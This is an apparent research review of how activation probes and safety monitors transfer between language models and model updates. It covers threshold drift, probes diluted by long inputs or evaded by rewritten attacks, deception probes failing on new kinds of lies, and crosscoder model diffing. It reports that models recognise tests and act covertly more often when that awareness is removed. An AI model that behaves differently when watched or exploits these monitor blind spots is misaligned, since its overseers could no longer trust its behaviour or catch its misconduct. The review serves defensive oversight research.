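Researchers can check without labels whether two models are broadly compatible. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connect several models to one shared space, so that a probe trained in that space can run on all of them. Before connecting a model, they fit a linear map from its activations to those of a Llama model. They then test whether a mapped activation is closer to Llama's activation for the same text than to Llama's activations for 4,095 other texts. Every candidate model passed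 this test either at least 90% of the time or at most 5%, and they kept only the models in the higher group.

Kim and colleagues trained probes for nine properties on four of these models and applied them unchanged to a fifth, OLMo-2-7B. Their average AUROC was 0.959 on OLMo and 0.966 on the original four. But the probe for biased text scored 0.853 on OLMo and at least 0.956 on each of the original four. So a particular probe can work poorly on a new model even if that model passes a general compatibility check.

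### The same AUROC with three times the false alarms

AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks its inputs. A deployed monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and the threshold can become wrong even if the ranking stays the same.

Suppose a probe's scores on harmless inputs are normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores on harmful inputs have the same spread but an average of 3. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. In the new model, both groups of scores shift by half a standard deviation, and the team keeps the old threshold.

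| | False alarms per million harmless inputs | Harmful inputs caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10,000 | 75% | 0.98 |
| New model, scores shift up | 34,000 | 88% | 0.98 |
| New model, scores shift down | 2,400 | 57% | 0.98 |

An upward shift raises the false-alarm rate to about 3.4%, which the people reviewing the alarms would soon notice. A downward shift is more dangerous, because the drop in false alarms looks like an improvement while the probe misses many more harmful inputs.

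The team can restore the 1% false-positive rate by running the probe on harmless inputs in the new model and choosing a new threshold. They need harmful examples only to measure how many harmful inputs the probe now catches.

When scores shift upward, the false-alarm rate rises proportionally more if the threshold is strict. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes systems that combine probes on a model's activations with a separate classifier. The systems are calibrated to refuse only 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. If scores were normally distributed, an upward shift of half a standard deviation would raise a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to about 0.48%, nearly five times as high.

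A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee good performance at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe meant to detect falsification on records of Gemini models working as agents under pressure. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a false-alarm rate of 2% it caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

### Probes after a model update

Developers often update a model after deploying it, and even these updates can break a probe. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, updated the models in twelve ways and reran the same probes.

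Some of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. After these updates, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 tests, and it never fell below 0.70. The other updates were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. After these updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of tests, or 54% when the model had also been quantized, and it fell below 0.70 in about 14%.

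The table combines all the updates. The changes are medians, in percentage points.

| What the probe detects | Change in AUROC | Change in share caught at 1% false alarms | Tests with a large AUROC drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | −2.4 | −10.0 | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | −1.4 | −11.7 | 21% |
| Private information | −8.9 | −6.7 | 57% |
| Requests the model should refuse | −0.5 | −3.3 | 8% |

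The probe for high-stakes situations lost little AUROC but missed many more cases at a strict threshold. Its examples came from templates, so it may not be typical. The probe for private information was the most fragile, possibly because two of the seven kinds of fine-tuning changed how the models handle such information.

The updated models usually still contained the information. Probes retrained on them typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the relevant direction. Duan calls this kind of failure "invisible without remeasurement" because the old probe's output doesn't show that the direction has moved.

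Duan also tried repairing the probes without labels, by fitting a map from the updated model's activations back to the original's. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, by a lenient standard that required only recovering half the lost AUROC or getting back above 0.70. The probes for harmful requests and private information recovered almost completely. Bakker and Louizos repeated part of the experiment with two Qwen models and found that probes based on angles to anchor texts lost less accuracy than ordinary probes after updates.

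Duan trained a predictor to rank probes by how likely an update was to break them, so that developers could check the most vulnerable ones first. It clearly beat simple averages on new types of update but barely beat them on a new model. The predictor had little to learn from because the study included only two models.

### Probes in production

Google uses probes in its deployed Gemini models to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe building such probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained the probes on Gemini's own activations, so the work does not test transfer between models, but it shows how much testing a probe needs even on the model it was made for.

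Each probe's threshold was set to minimize a weighted error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and nearly all alarms would otherwise come from harmless users. A false alarm on a legitimate question about security counted less than a missed attack. These weights can carry over to another model, but the threshold depends on a particular probe's scores on a particular model.

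The probes' worst failures came from long inputs. A simple linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose a request has 50 tokens that score 4, and every other token in the input scores −1. With 10 other tokens, the average is about 3.2, above a threshold of 0. If the user pastes the same request into 100,000 tokens of code, the average is almost −1, and the probe doesn't flag it. In Google's tests, a probe of this kind missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

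Using the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but a long text also contains more tokens that could score high by chance. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long inputs. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection, so the researchers don't claim to have solved deliberate evasion.

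Researchers have combined probes with a language model that reads the input. The probe classifies the clear cases, and the language model classifies those near the probe's threshold. When the language model handled about 8% of inputs, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier are more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which is a reason to expect this improvement. A classifier that reads only text doesn't depend on the monitored model's activations, so it could provide some protection while a team refits its probes for a new model.

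### Probes for deception

A deception probe can fail on a new kind of lie even when the model stays the same. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on Mistral-Small-24B and tested them on four kinds of lies not in the training data. One linear probe caught 99% of the lies the model told to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it was human. It caught almost none of the lies in which the model denied knowing how to do something dangerous. Its AUROC on those was 0.13, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it usually scored the lies as more honest than the truthful answers.

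Moustafa and colleagues also tested a method that had worked almost perfectly in a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. After each response, the researchers add the question "Was your last response deceptive?", fill in the answer "No", and apply a probe to the resulting activations. The average AUROC across the four kinds of lies was only 0.41. When they trained a new probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, the average was 0.93. So the activations did differ between lies and honest answers. But the new probes may have learned some things specific to each dataset, and Moustafa and colleagues call the 0.93 optimistic.

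*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) describes the same weakness in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Deception probes score above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but become unreliable when the kind of text changes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that 70.6% of the variation in their performance came from the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. Choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception raised AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best one for each kind raised it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper bound because those probes were chosen after seeing the results.

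If a deception probe flags nothing after it is moved to a new model, the result is especially hard to interpret, because the new model's outputs may contain a kind of lie that the probe would have missed in the original model too.

The test data may not carry over either. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains a separate lie detector for each of four open models. A response counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is therefore a lie rather than a mistake only if the model otherwise answers "Canberra", so a team has to check which questions the new model answers correctly before labelling its responses. The available data also varied by model. Of three further kinds of lies, there were examples of all three for Llama, two each for Mistral and Qwen,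 and one for Gemma.

### Features that only one model has

A tool built on one model doesn't cover anything that only the next model has. If nobody built a probe for a behaviour because the old model never showed it, transferring the existing probes won't detect that behaviour, however accurate the maps between the models are. To find it, researchers need a method that compares the models without a predefined list of what to look for.

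Crosscoders, the SAEs trained on two models at once, do this in three steps:

1. Run the same text through models A and B and record both activations.
2. Score every dictionary entry on each activation, average the two scores, and keep only the highest averages.
3. Use the remaining entries to reconstruct both activations. Each entry has one direction for A, called d_A, and one for B, called d_B.

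If an entry matters only in A, its direction for B should be close to zero. Researchers measure this with the ratio

r = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

which is 0.5 for an entry that both models use equally and 1 for an entry that only A uses. The trouble is that training favours shared entries, since an entry that helps to reconstruct both activations reduces the error more than an entry that helps with one.

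In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. Even the 500 entries most specific to Llama had an average ratio of 0.89, so they still contributed to Qwen's reconstruction. To solve this, they use a dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary in advance into entries for one model, entries for the other and shared entries. An entry reserved for one model has no direction for the other, so training can't turn it into a shared one.

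Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the method on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. The dedicated version found more of these 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially with small dictionaries, but it usually also mislabelled more entries as exclusive. They think this is a good trade for safety work, because a researcher can test and discard a false lead but can't investigate a feature the method missed.

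In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, one of the features reserved for Qwen represented agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers added the feature's direction and gave a more truthful answer when they subtracted it. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.

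The researchers then compared GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen3-8B model that DeepSeek had trained further. The DeepSeek model also had a feature for Communist Party positions. GPT-OSS had a feature that controls refusals over copyright, and strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers expected the political features because of earlier work, but they didn't know about the copyright feature, so it is better evidence that the method can find something new.

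To check that a feature is exclusive to one model, they used a score that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map between the two models and used it to transfer the feature's direction from one to the other. They then steered both models, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the resulting behaviour from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a score of 5 means the transferred direction had no similar effect. All the political, copyright and identity features they highlight scored 5.

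A score of 5 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a linear map can lose a direction that the receiving model has. Armstrong and colleagues found that maps fitted on the wrong kind of text carried over almost none of a refusal direction's effect. If the text used to fit the map between Llama and Qwen rarely mentioned Chinese politics, a feature for that subject could score 5 even if Llama had a similar one. Measuring how well the map covers each feature would help to show whether a score of 5 reflects a missing feature or a gap in the map.

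Jiralerspong and Bricken use "exclusive" to mean that Llama has no single direction corresponding to Qwen's, though Llama can still discuss the Communist Party's positions.

The researchers choose the number of exclusive features, so it also does not measure how much two models differ. They set the exclusive share at 5%, or about 6,500 of the dictionary's 131,072 entries, and training will use most of these however similar the models are. Most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. With shares of 1% and 3%, the method still found the two main political features but missed some narrower ones, such as a feature for Taiwan's sovereignty.

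Results also depend on the random seed, as with ordinary SAEs. The broad feature for Communist Party positions appeared in all five runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and the narrower features in two or three. A single run that finds no new features is therefore weak evidence that the new model has none. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screen.

### Who can check frontier models

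Nearly all the published evidence on transferring tools between models comes from open models, because researchers need activations from both models and the weights of most frontier models are closed. Developers could run the same experiments on their own closed models, but outsiders can't, so they don't know whether a probe trained on an open 8B model, or on last year's version of a closed model, would work on a new frontier model.

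Developers already rely on such tools for safety claims. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes how Anthropic used probes and other tools to look for signs that its Mythos Preview model recognized when it was being tested. Explicit statements of this appeared in the model's text at a rate of 0.8%, while the tools found unstated signs at a rate of 6.5%. Anthropic also suppressed the related internal directions during some tests and found that certain kinds of misbehaviour increased. An outside evaluator who sees only the model's text can't repeat either experiment or check how often the probes were wrong.

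Probes are also harder to check when a model recognizes tests. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to remove its remarks about being tested, and the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, responses collected in tests will contain too few examples of the behaviour that a probe is meant to catch.

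As of May 2026, Apollo was still asking for access to activations as a standard part of outside evaluations, and for the ability to steer models wherever a developer's own staff can. Apollo evaluates models for the frontier developers, so it has an interest in getting more access, but IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* also says that Apollo, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lack the time and access they need to test models rigorously. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends common definitions of access levels, so that developers and evaluators mean the same thing by "white-box".

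According to Apollo, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes activations and gradients, "as appropriate", in adequate access for a developer's in-house evaluators. Apollo wants outside evaluators to get equivalent access unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

Without access to a closed model's activations, researchers can run its text through an open model and apply a probe there. *AgentDecept* did this for Gemini, using the activations of the open model GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed Gemini's records. This can work if the text contains signs of the deception. But GLM's activations depend only on what Gemini wrote, so the method can't detect a lie that Gemini represented internally but that left no trace in the text.
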